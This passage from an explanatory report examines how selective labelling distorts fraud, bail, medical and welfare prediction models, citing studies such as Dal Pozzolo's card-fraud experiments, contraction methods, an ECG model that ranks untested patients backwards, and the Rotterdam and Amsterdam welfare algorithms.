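The main test used an artificial set of accounts with 102,429 entries, including 850 anomalies of eight known kinds. A model ranked the entries, a simulated auditor who never erred reviewed the top 25, and the researchers retrained the model on the findings. They repeated this until the auditor had reviewed 100 entries. The retrained model was a neural network that pushed confirmed anomalies away from the other entries and scored each remaining entry by its distance from the centre of the normal ones.

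Retraining changes a model's ranking even without new labels, so Gronewald and colleagues added a control. It went through the same rounds of retraining but never received the auditor's findings. The results, averaged over three runs, were as follows:

| | Anomalies in 100 reviews | Kinds found, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking, without retraining | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Retraining without the findings | 40.3 | 3.3 |
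| Retraining with the findings | 68.3 | 3.0 |

Feeding the auditor's findings back to the model greatly increased the number of anomalies found but not the number of kinds. In each run with feedback, a single kind made up 79% to 91% of the anomalies found, compared with 57% to 80% in the control. Feedback also led the model away from a kind of anomaly it could already find. In one run, the original ranking included 46 entries with suspiciously high amounts and 15 payments through a shadow bank account, but with feedback the auditor found only nine of the high amounts and 55 shadow-account payments.

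The auditor never saw four of the eight kinds of anomaly in any run, with or without feedback, and these made up 450 of the 850 anomalies. The blind spots were already present in the original ranking, and feedback didn't remove them.

A separate model trained on labels for all eight kinds helps explain why. Its first 1,000 entries included 79% of the suspicious weekend entries and 43% of the delayed ones, two of the kinds that the auditor never saw. Labels for these kinds would evidently have helped if the auditor had ever reached one. But the model found none of the 20 "cross-linked clearings", entries that settle a payment against an unrelated transaction. Such an entry looks normal until someone compares it with the transaction it refers to, and the model processed only one entry at a time. When the researchers scored entries by such a comparison, all 20 appeared in the first 1,000. More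 labels alone would probably not have helped here, because the model lacked the necessary features.

This is fairly direct but limited evidence that lessons from checked cases may not carry over. The researchers did only three runs, all on one artificial set of accounts that the first author had helped to create, and they added the control while revising the paper. They also tested feedback on four real companies' accounts with planted anomalies. The number of anomalies found in 100 reviews rose from between 12 and 27 to between 29 and 76, but they hadn't recorded which kinds the auditor found. A longer trial might also have reached more kinds, since 100 reviews cover only about 0.1% of the entries.

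### Other ways to reach an unchecked case

Organisations rarely let one model choose every case. An investigator at the insurer who looks into a dishonest garage from group A might also find its invoices in group B, just as bank investigators check a stolen card's other payments.

A second detector can also find what the first one misses, as the new model did in the platform abuse trial. Gronewald and colleagues found something similar when they compared nine detectors on the artificial accounts. The detector that found the most anomalies in its first 1,000 entries didn't reach a cross-linked clearing until entry 4,641. Two simpler detectors, which look for rare values in each field, found far fewer anomalies but reached all eight kinds of anomaly within 1,386 and 1,103 entries.

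However, those two detectors reached only two kinds in their first 250 entries, because they also ranked many unusual but legitimate entries highly. A team with time for 100 reviews would have gained little variety by switching to one of them. A second detector is useful only if the organisation reviews enough of its entries to reach the cases the first one misses.

### Fraudsters who find the gap

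Fraudsters can make a blind spot worse by moving their claims into it. Whenever the insurer pays a false claim without reviewing it, the person who filed it learns something about which claims escape review. Suppose fraudsters then move 100 of their monthly claims from group A to group B. The fraud rate falls to 10% in group A and rises to 40% in group B. The insurer's reviews, still all in group A, now find 50 frauds instead of 100, although the total number of frauds is still 580. A manager could easily mistake this drop for a fall in fraud.

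Dhama notes that criminals could concentrate on payments whose fraud labels arrive slowly, such as cross-border purchases with long disputes. They wouldn't need access to the model, because knowing which disputes take longest would be enough. He raises this as a theoretical risk and gives no examples of criminals doing it.

If enough fraudsters move, they can also expose the blind spot by accident. Suppose they nearly abandon group A, and its fraud rate falls to 1.5%. Reviewers find about seven frauds in 500 claims, and the retrained model lowers its estimate for group A below the 2% it still gives group B. The next month, reviewers check group B and find at least 150 frauds. Default labels could prevent this discovery. After a year of default labels, the estimate for group B would be 0.15%, and the estimate for group A would have to fall below that before reviewers switched to group B.

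Large-scale fraud may also leave traces that don't depend on the original model. During the attack on Grab, the company's staff wrote rules based on the number of top-ups, the amounts and the share of failed attempts, but He and Loh point out that attackers can stay below such thresholds. Attackers have more difficulty changing how they get the money out. He and Loh argue that organised fraudsters can't operate on a large scale, keep costs low and spread their proceeds over many recipients all at once, so they tend to reuse a few merchants or drivers.

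Their method therefore looks for merchants with an unusually high share of customers who show some minor warning sign, such as a tampered phone. On the day they examined, this pointed to just seven merchants, even though a tampered phone has no direct connection with stolen cards. It caught all 81 known fraudsters whose phones showed the sign, but these were only 56% of the known fraudsters. He and Loh also concede that the method is poorly suited to infrequent fraud by people acting alone. A policyholder who exaggerates one claim a year in group B would leave no such concentration.

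## What the usual performance measures cannot show

A team can miss an entire kind of fraud and still report excellent results, because most of the figures managers see describe only the cases the team reviewed. The insurer that never checked group B had a precision of 20%, just as its model predicted.

### Known precision, unknown recall

Suppose an organisation receives 100,000 cases, reviews the 1,000 that its model scores highest and confirms that 300 of them are bad. If the verdicts are correct, precision is 300 in 1,000, or 30%. Recall is the same 300 divided by the number of all bad cases, including any among the 99,000 that nobody reviewed. Without outside signals, that total could be anything from 300 to 99,300:

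| Bad cases among the 99,000 unreviewed | True rate of bad cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 100% |
| 99 (0.1%) | 0.4% | 75% |
| 990 (1%) | 1.3% | 23% |
| 29,700 (30%) | 30% | 1% |
| All 99,000 | 99.3% | 0.3% |

The last row is absurd, but only an assumption can exclude it. Even assuming that unreviewed cases are bad no more often than reviewed ones, which seems natural because the model picked the riskiest for review, the rate among unreviewed cases could be as high as 30% and recall as low as 1%. That assumption can also be false, as it was at the insurer, where the unreviewed group B contained more fraud than group A. Recall varies widely even across the realistic rows. The model catches three-quarters of the bad cases if 0.1% of the unreviewed cases are bad, but less than a quarter if 1% are.

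The organisation cannot reliably estimate how many bad cases it missed by adding up the model's scores for the unreviewed ones, because those scores come from the model whose mistakes it wants to find. The insurer's model would have predicted 20 frauds a month in group B, where there were 300. De-Arteaga and colleagues object similarly to methods that rely on a model's own confidence estimates, because nobody can assess the model's accuracy on the unlabelled cases. Checking some cases at random estimates recall more directly.

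Default labels can hide the problem. If the database records every unreviewed case as "genuine", every recorded bad case is one that the model flagged, and standard software will calculate a recall of 100%. Liu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but that documents reporting accuracy only for observed outcomes may leave out the cases that matter most.

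Past reviews are also a poor basis for choosing a new model. Suppose a new model flags 1,000 of the same 100,000 cases. The old model had flagged 400 of these, and reviewers confirmed 200 of those as bad. Nobody has reviewed the other 600. If the organisation counts them as genuine, the new model's precision appears to be 20%, below the old model's 30%. The true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

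If reviewers now check the 600 and confirm 160 more, the new model has found 360 bad cases and the old one 300. The new model's recall is therefore 1.2 times the old model's. The organisation can work out this ratio without knowing either recall, because both are divided by the same unknown total of bad cases.

### Why detections fall

The number of confirmed cases equals the number of bad cases multiplied by recall. If a team that reviews 1,000 cases a month confirms 300 one month and 200 the next, it can't tell from these figures which of the two has fallen:

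| | Bad cases | Recall | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 400 | 75% | 300 |
| Second month, if there is less fraud | 267 | 75% | 200 |
| Second month, if the model has got worse | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Second month, if fraud has doubled and the model misses most of it | 800 | 25% | 200 |

Precision falls from 30% to 20% in every version of the second month, so it does not help to tell them apart.

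Precision depends on the amount of fraud. In the card payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, it was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest fraudulent cards, and peaked in February 2015, the month with the most. It rose between those months even for a model that they never retrained.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore also divide precision by the highest precision possible that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones, precision is 0.4, but no model could have exceeded 0.5, so the adjusted figure is 0.8. On any day with fewer fraudulent cards than checks, the adjusted figure equals recall, counted in cards. A bank can calculate it only after disputes have revealed the frauds it missed, so they recommend it for tests on past data. A tax office has no such disputes, so it cannot calculate the figure this way even later.

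### When training on verdicts works

In 2017 Dal Pozzolo and colleagues published one of the more detailed tests of what happens when a model learns from its own alerts. They replayed more than 75 million online payments from 2013 to 2015, and assumed that investigators checked 100 cards a day. All their models were *random forests*, which average the predictions of many simple decision trees. The models differed in the labels they trained on. The results for 2014–2015 were as follows:

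| Training labels | Precision of alerts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' verdicts from the last 15 days | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| All payments from eight earlier days, with labels that arrive a week late | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Recent verdicts and late labels in a single training set | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Verdicts and late labels in separate models, with their scores averaged | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Every payment from the last week, correctly labelled (an ideal that no bank could achieve) | 0.63 | 0.96 |

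The model trained only on verdicts had higher precision than the ideal model but a lower AUC. This is possible because precision depends only on the few payments ranked highest, while AUC, the chance that a random fraud scores higher than a random genuine payment, depends on where every fraud ranks.

On a day with 100,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, a model might rank all 200 frauds just below the first 5,000 genuine payments. Each fraud outranks 95% of the genuine payments, so the AUC is 0.95, but an investigator who checks the top 100 payments finds no fraud. Another model might put 73 frauds in the top 100 and scatter the other 127 at random among the remaining payments. Its precision in the top 100 is 73%, but its AUC is only about 0.68.

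Dal Pozzolo and colleagues conclude that a model learns to rank the most suspicious payments best from equally suspicious examples. Training on verdicts helps it distinguish frauds from genuine payments that look odd. A training set of all payments consists mostly of ordinary purchases, which help a model rank less suspicious payments but are of little use for ranking the most suspicious ones. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the verdict-only model used 15 days of data and the ideal model used seven. However, those seven days contained roughly 1.3 million payments, far more than investigators could check in 15 days.

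Averaging the two models' scores worked best. With so many payments each day, only those with an average score close to 1 become alerts, so a payment needs a high score from both models. One model was trained on recent suspicious cases, and the other on a full range of payments, including frauds that only a cardholder noticed. When the researchers chose the best weights for each day with hindsight, the weights averaged 0.52 and the gain over equal weights was minimal.

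The averaged model was also less affected by a sudden shift in behaviour, which the researchers created by joining payments from two separate months. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the averaged model, compared with 12.5% for the model that used only late labels.

They then tried to correct the verdict-only model for selection with *importance weighting*, which weights each training example in inverse proportion to its selection probability. This lowered the model's precision from 0.73 to 0.68 in 2014–2015 and from 0.73 to 0.59 in 2013, and lowered its AUC in both periods.

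Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attribute the drop in precision to the fact that riskier payments are more likely to be selected and therefore get less weight. A payment with a 50% chance of selection gets one-fiftieth of the weight of a payment with a 1% chance, so the correction reduces the influence of the examples that help most at the top of the ranking. As a check, they replaced the verdicts with a random selection of payments above €500, so that selection did not depend on fraud once the amount was known. Weighting then improved the model. However, the weighted models used a different type of random forest than the original, so the weights may not explain the whole drop in precision.

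This experiment is good evidence that training on reviewer verdicts does not always harm a model. For a team that can make only 100 checks a day, a biased sample of verdicts was more useful than a complete set of labels. But the experiment provides little evidence about blind spots, although the verdict-only model's lower AUC suggests that it ranked frauds outside its usual alerts poorly. The best model also needed the late labels, which include disputes. Frauds that neither an investigator nor a cardholder noticed were labelled genuine in both training and testing, so these figures do not measure how well the models detect them.

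### Learning from the most lenient decision-maker

People who make the same kind of decision often differ in how strict they are, and a lenient person's decisions reveal outcomes that a strict person's decisions would hide. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences to compare a model with human decision-makers. The method, *contraction*, works as follows for bail:

1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose she handles 100 defendants and releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear in court.
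2. Rank the 90 released defendants by the model's estimate of their risk.
3. Remove the riskiest 20, as if the model had jailed them. Suppose that 10 of the 18 who failed to appear are among them.
4. Divide the remaining eight failures by all 100 defendants. The model's failure rate is 8% at a release rate of 70%.
5. Compare this with a stricter judge who releases 70 of 100 similar defendants. If 12 of those fail to appear, the model does better by four percentage points.

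This calculation uses only observed outcomes. The comparison still works even if the judges used unrecorded information, such as a defendant's manner in court.

The method needs judges who differ in leniency but receive similar defendants. Assigning cases by lottery would ensure that the defendants are similar. The most lenient judge must also have decided enough cases for a reliable estimate. Since no outcomes exist for the ten defendants she jailed, the method can't test a model that releases more than 90% of defendants.

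The calculation keeps those ten defendants in jail even if the model would have released some of them. Contraction therefore tests the model as a second filter after a lenient judge. The result applies to the model alone only if it would also have jailed all ten.

### Bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) applied this idea to about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on age, the current charge and criminal record to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear. Cases go largely to whichever judge is on duty, so judges who work in the same court at similar times see similar defendants on average.

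The researchers took the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and let the model choose which of them to jail, until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The model's choices prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges' choices did. The stricter judges were evidently jailing some people who were less risky than others they released.

The study's best-known figures come from a different calculation, in which the model ranks all defendants and decides whom to release. At the judges' jailing rate, this policy would reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures. But the policy would release some defendants whom the judges had jailed. Nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated it from released defendants with similar records.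 These figures therefore depend on the missing-at-random assumption, which contraction avoids.

Judges may also have aims that the model leaves out. A judge who jails a defendant because she fears he will be violent has not misjudged whether he would return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise this problem, which limits any comparison that grades people on a single outcome.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) later examined judges who already had an algorithm's recommendation. It also used differences between judges to deal with missing outcomes, and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This fits the New York results, but the study covered judges in one setting and did not include investigators who can telephone a cardholder.

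### What contraction would need in a review team

In a review team, the investigator who opens the most cases corresponds to the lenient judge, because opening a case reveals its outcome. Suppose investigators receive similar batches of 100 insurance claims and choose which to open. One investigator opens 60 claims. The model ranks those 60, and its top 40 contain 10 frauds. If a colleague opens 40 claims from a similar batch and finds eight frauds, the model has chosen better than the colleague.

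For this to work, the team has to assign batches at random, let investigators choose which claims to open, and record the ones they don't open. Few of the systems described so far work this way. At a typical bank, the model picks the alerts and investigators open all of them, so there are no differences between investigators' choices to compare.

Even if investigators choose which cases to open, their batches usually come from the model's alerts. Contraction can then show who chooses best from those alerts, but it provides no information about cases the model didn't flag. To learn about those cases, at least one investigator would have to open most of a batch drawn from all incoming cases. A tax office might manage that for one type of return, but a bank that can check only one payment in a thousand could not.

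### Limits on the missing outcomes

If nobody can observe the missing outcomes, an organisation can still calculate the best and worst results they allow. D’Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues do this when comparing an AI system with the people who currently decide. Suppose a loan officer and an AI system each judge the same 100 applications, but only the officer's decisions take effect:

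| Loan officer | AI system | Applicants | Would they repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 55 | Known |
| Accepts | Refuses | 5 | Known: 3 default and 2 repay |
| Refuses | Accepts | 15 | Unknown |
| Refuses | Refuses | 25 | Unknown |

Only disagreements affect the comparison, so the 25 applicants whom both refuse don't matter. Where the AI system is stricter than the officer, it is right about three applicants and wrong about two, so it makes one fewer error. Where it is more generous, the result depends on whether the 15 applicants the officer refused would have repaid, which is unknown because they never received a loan. Overall, the AI system makes 16 fewer errors than the officer if all 15 would have repaid, and 14 more if all would have defaulted.

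The width of this range depends only on the share of applicants whom the officer refuses and the AI system accepts, and on the relative weights given to the two kinds of error. If the AI system never accepted anyone the officer refused, the comparison would be exact. Contraction similarly gives exact results because its simulated decisions are always stricter than the lenient judge's.

A randomised trial can do better. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 100 applicants to officers who use AI advice and 100 to officers who don't. With advice, officers accept 70 applicants, of whom seven default. Without it, they accept 60, of whom six default. Let *T* be the number in each group who would default if accepted, which is the same on average because of the random assignment. The errors are:

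with advice: 7 + (30 − (*T* − 7)) = 44 − *T*

without advice: 6 + (40 − (*T* − 6)) = 52 − *T*

In each line, the first number counts accepted applicants who default, and the brackets count refused applicants who would have repaid. *T* is unknown, but it cancels when the totals are compared, so officers with advice make eight fewer errors. The errors of the AI system on its own could still only be given as a range, because nobody acts on its decisions. Data from both groups of officers give a narrower range than contraction, which would compare the system with the more lenient group alone.

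Several papers from 2026 extend this approach. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) calculates the smallest and largest possible difference in performance between two models across all possible labels for the items nobody has reviewed. If one model performs better in every case, the organisation can choose it without reviewing the rest. The calculation has to assume the same labels for both models, because separate ranges could pair one model's best case with the other's worst, although the two can't occur together.

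Liu and colleagues ask whether an algorithm already in use could be on the *fairness-accuracy frontier*. An algorithm is on this frontier if no alternative makes fewer errors for one group without making more for the other or widening the gap between the groups' selection rates. To test this without assuming anything about why labels are missing, they fill in every missing label with the current algorithm's own decision, which is the most favourable choice for that algorithm. An alternative that still beats it would therefore beat it whatever the missing labels are.

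Leaving fairness aside, suppose the current algorithm clears all 100 cases of a certain kind. Reviewers have labelled 80 of them and found 70 bad. Even if the 20 missing labels are all "good", clearing all 100 cases produces 70 errors and flagging them all produces only 30, so flagging is better whatever the missing labels are. Now suppose reviewers have labelled only 20 cases and found 18 bad. If the 80 missing labels are all "good", clearing all 100 cases produces 18 errors and flagging them all produces 82. The organisation therefore can't rule out the current algorithm, even though 90% of the cases reviewers checked were bad.

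The test is therefore most useful where most cases have labels, as in lending, and has little power where a team reviews only one case in a hundred. It also requires every kind of case to have some labels of both outcomes, so it doesn't cover complete blind spots. The October 2026 draft proves these results but doesn't yet apply them to real data.

An organisation can also use ranges to decide which missing outcomes to check next. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range for the average loss in the worst cases, and ranks missing outcomes by how much checking each one would narrow that range per unit of cost. Within that framework, checking the highest-ranked outcomes first is the best use of a budget.

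### A heart model that ranks untested patients backwards

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, describe a case in which models' reported performance was badly wrong, although all these difficulties could in principle leave it roughly right. They studied models that use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm this condition by threading a catheter into the arteries, but do so for only a small minority of emergency patients.

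The researchers adapted three existing ECG models to predict whether a patient would have a stent or bypass operation within ten days. They used data from 2,437 hospital visits in which doctors had performed this test. Among tested patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770, which seems fairly good.

The researchers then examined 65,854 visits in which patients had neither this test nor a stress test. These patients had no diagnosis to compare with the models' scores, so the researchers used major heart problems and deaths within 30 days as an independent check. All three models did worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer of these outcomes.

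A simplified example shows how this can happen. Some heart disease is invisible on an ECG. Suppose 10% of patients have this hidden disease, whatever their ECG looks like. A further 27% of patients with an abnormal ECG have disease that it does show. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. If the ECG is normal, they test 80% of patients with hidden disease, because of symptoms or blood results, but only 5% of the others. For every 1,000 patients with each kind of ECG, the results are:

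| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Ill among tested patients | 80 of 125 (64%) | 333 of 900 (37%) |
| Ill among untested patients | 20 of 875 (2%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |

A model trained on the tested patients correctly learns that a normal ECG means higher risk among them, because the patients with normal ECGs who were tested had worried their doctors for reasons the ECG doesn't show. Among untested patients, a normal ECG means lower risk.

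In simulations, Schubert and colleagues found that this reversal occurred only when testing was selective and the model could not detect some of the disease. With fully selective testing, a model performed worse than chance once undetectable disease made up about 35–40% of cases. A model trained only on detectable disease stayed above chance.

They also tested this explanation on real patients, by training separate models on about 14,000 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the dataset had undergone the catheter test. Each model learned to predict one form of the disease or all three main forms together. The researchers then applied the models to the American emergency patients:

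| Disease the model learned to predict | AUC, tested patients | AUC, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| All three forms together | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Sudden blockage of an artery, often visible on an ECG | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina, often invisible on an ECG | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A hospital that compared these models only on tested patients would choose the one trained on all forms together, which is almost useless for untested patients. The blockage model looks worse on tested patients but is far better on untested ones. Among untested patients, 2.7% of the tenth it scored lowest had a serious problem within 30 days, compared with 30.5% of the tenth it scored highest. For the angina model, the rate was 34.3% in the lowest-scored tenth and 5.7% in the highest.

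The two AUC columns measure different outcomes, so the difference between them does not exactly measure lost performance. Serious problems within 30 days can have causes other than missed heart disease, and some missed heart disease causes no problem that soon. Doctors may also avoid invasive tests in very frail patients, who are more likely to die whatever their ECG shows. The researchers found much the same pattern when they counted only deaths, but that does not rule out frailty as an explanation. The contrast between the blockage and angina models is stronger evidence, because both were evaluated on the same untested patients and outcomes.

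Correcting for selection may not solve the problem. In the simulations, weighting patients by their chance of being tested did not prevent the reversal when the researchers estimated that chance from the model's inputs alone. Weighting did prevent it when they used the true probabilities, which also depended on symptoms and blood results that had influenced the doctors but were not among the model's inputs.

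## When some groups are checked more than others

Unequal checking occurs when an organisation checks one group more often than another group that breaks the rules equally often. The checks then record more offenders in the first group. If the organisation labels everyone it didn't check "honest", the rate of offenders in its records is

recorded rate = selection probability × share of checked people who are offenders

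A group can have a high recorded rate because its members offend more, because someone checks them more, or both.

Suppose a welfare office pays benefits to 10,000 people in Eastside and 10,000 in Westside, and 10% in each district break the rules. In each district, 1,000 people have gaps in their paperwork. Of these, 550 (55%) break the rules, compared with 450 (5%) of the other 9,000. The office checks 2,000 people in Eastside but only 500 in Westside. What it finds depends on how it chooses them:

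| How the office chooses | Eastside: rule-breakers found | Westside: rule-breakers found |
|---|---|---|
| By lottery in both districts | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| People with gaps in their paperwork first | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 275 of 500 (55%) |
| By tip-offs in Eastside, 30% of them correct, and by lottery in Westside | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

With the lottery, the rate per check is correct in both districts, so a model trained only on checked people would treat the districts alike. But with default labels, the recorded rates are 2% and 0.5%, so Eastside looks four times as risky.

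Checking incomplete paperwork first makes Westside look riskier than Eastside. All 500 Westside checks go to people with gaps in their paperwork, while half of the Eastside checks go to people with complete paperwork, who are mostly honest. A model that used the district but not the paperwork would rate Westside residents as nearly twice as risky. Following tip-offs instead makes Eastside look three times as risky. Checks find offenders at the same rate in two equally honest groups only if the selection method is equally good at picking them out in both.

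### Unequal medical testing

In medicine, Chang and Wiens study a combination of unequal testing and default labels that Chang and colleagues called *disparate censorship* in 2022. In their model, a patient's recorded features affect both the chance of illness and the doctor's decision to order a test. The patient's group, such as sex, can also influence that decision, but it makes no difference to the chance of illness once the features are known.

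Suppose 20% of both men and women with certain symptoms have heart disease, and doctors test 60% of the men and 30% of the women. If untested patients are labeled by default as not having the disease, the recorded rates are 12% for men and 6% for women. A model trained on these records may recommend fewer tests for women, which would leave even more of their illness unrecorded. Chang and Wiens cite earlier research showing that doctors undertest and underdiagnose women for cardiovascular disease.

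Training only on tested patients would give the correct 20% for both sexes here, but it fails if doctors use unrecorded information to decide whom to test, as they did with the American heart patients.

Even if doctors test both sexes equally, a test that misses the disease more often in women will cause a larger share of ill women than ill men to be recorded as healthy. To handle this, Chang and Wiens suggest counting a patient as tested only if the result is confirmed to be correct.

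### Retraining on unequal records

Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen (2023), in *Look and You Will Find It*, simulated what happens when a fraud model starts with unequal records and then retrains on its own alerts. They adjusted artificial card payments so that 10% of both men's and women's payments were fraudulent. In the 6,500 payments used for initial training, they set the fraud rate at 5% for women and tried many rates for men.

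The simulation ran for 25 days. Each day, 3,340 new payments arrived, investigators checked the 1%, 5% or 10% with the highest scores, and the model retrained on all the labels collected so far. The investigators made no mistakes, cardholders never reported fraud, and the fraudsters never changed their methods.

When the initial data overstated fraud among men, the model wrongly flagged more of their payments, and when the data understated it, the model missed more fraud. The inequality grew over time when investigators made few checks. When they checked 10% of payments, they saw a wide enough variety of cases to correct the records, but that took 334 checks a day, about as many as there were frauds. The imaginary card issuer from earlier makes 100 checks a day and has 200 frauds, so it can't count on the same correction.

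Weerts and colleagues then reserved part of the daily checks for payments the model would not have flagged. They started with fraud rates of 30% for one sex and 5% for the other, and investigators checked 5% of payments, or 167 a day. When a tenth of those checks were random, the alerts became more balanced but the model's error rates did not improve. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because 17 random checks a day would find fewer than two frauds on average.

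*Uncertainty sampling*, which selects the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, worked better. It reduced the differences in error rates between the sexes, and reduced them more when a larger share of the checks was assigned this way. But it relies on the model's estimate of its uncertainty, and Weerts and colleagues warn that it may keep selecting cases that are inherently hard to classify.

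Uncertainty sampling can also miss confident mistakes, because it usually favours estimates close to 50%. It would have sent the insurer's reviewers back to group A, estimated at 20%, rather than to the overlooked group B, estimated at 2%. The simulation is also preliminary. It used a single artificial dataset, and the researchers left repeated runs for future work.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

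Real welfare systems are harder to interpret, because nobody knows the true rate of rule-breaking in each group. The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to score them, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients in an average year. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, hundreds of people lost their benefits.

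Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and published its findings with *WIRED* in 2023. Its reporters also had the training data, which the city had accidentally disclosed, but not the fraud labels. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the city chose some people in the data at random and others through anonymous tips or themed investigations, which might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city retrained the model every year on data that included people the model itself had selected.

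About half of the people in the training data had a fraud label, compared with about 21% of recipients in a random sample. This makes the model's scores too high. Because the city picked people from the top of a ranking, this changes who gets investigated only if selection inflates some groups' scores more than others. In an example from Braun and colleagues, if tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations, and women are more likely to be selected through tips, the model will associate being a woman with fraud.

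The data also included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Age still influenced the score more than any other feature, and younger people scored higher, even though the model had very little direct evidence about people under 27.

To see how each characteristic affected the score, the reporters copied the training data and changed one characteristic for everyone. When they changed everyone's Dutch to poor, people were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as when they changed it to good. People were 1.25 times as likely to be in that group when everyone was listed as a woman as when everyone was listed as a man. When the reporters changed several characteristics at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

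This is good evidence of how the model treated these characteristics, but it doesn't show that the scores were inaccurate. Without labels, the reporters couldn't compare error rates for men and women, or check whether men and women with the same score committed fraud equally often. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a model designed to find fraud should give higher scores to groups that commit more of it. They add that a group's recorded fraud rate could also be high because past investigations concentrated on that group.

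Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The city accepted that the model was biased and said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam tried harder to avoid these problems. In 2019, it began designing a model, Smart Check, to select new welfare applications for investigation, a choice caseworkers normally make. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one enforcement officer would check the model's recommendation, a second would investigate, and another official would decide on the application.

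Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, which did not include sex, age or nationality. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

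The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
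| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The city wanted the share of applicants who were wrongly flagged to be the same in every group. An organisation can calculate this share from verdicts on flagged cases alone. To calculate the share of people wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating, it must also know which unflagged applicants needed investigating, and here that depended on caseworkers' judgement.

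The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but its flags were right more often for them (67% of the time) than for Dutch applicants (60%). Both can be true because the share of applicants recorded as worth investigating differed between the groups. The figures imply that it was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones.

The city's own analysis found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women, whereas the model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants and men. The model therefore didn't simply copy the caseworkers' bias. The example of Eastside and Westside suggests a possible explanation. If caseworkers sent too many honest Dutch applicants to investigators, a smaller share of the investigations of Dutch applicants would have found a problem, and a model trained on those results would learn that Dutch applicants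 were safer. The published figures are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

The city then *reweighted* the training data, making some examples count more than others. It gave less weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and did the reverse for applicants who had not needed investigating. For example, if investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones, the city could make both rates 50% by counting each non-Western problem case as 5/6 of a case and each Western one as 5/4. Each clean case would count as 5/4 for non-Western applicants and 5/6 for Western ones.

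The calculation works equally well whether the original difference was real or came from biased selection. It also adds no information about people nobody investigated. On the test data, it nearly eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants but increased the difference between parents and other applicants.

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed one, although earlier tests had suggested it was 20% more accurate than they were. The city stopped the project that November and returned to caseworker screening, which it had also found to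 be biased.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for the real population. Cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among new applicants. This is the clearest sign that selective training data harmed the model. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of them overall, one sex's rate would be at least 22% higher than the other's about one time in ten even if the model were unbiased. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier data. The pilot shows that a correction that works on old data may fail on new cases, but not why this one failed.

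### Race and American tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US Internal Revenue Service audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though the agency doesn't record taxpayers' race and so can't use it to choose whom to audit. The researchers had access to 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly from 2014, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*.

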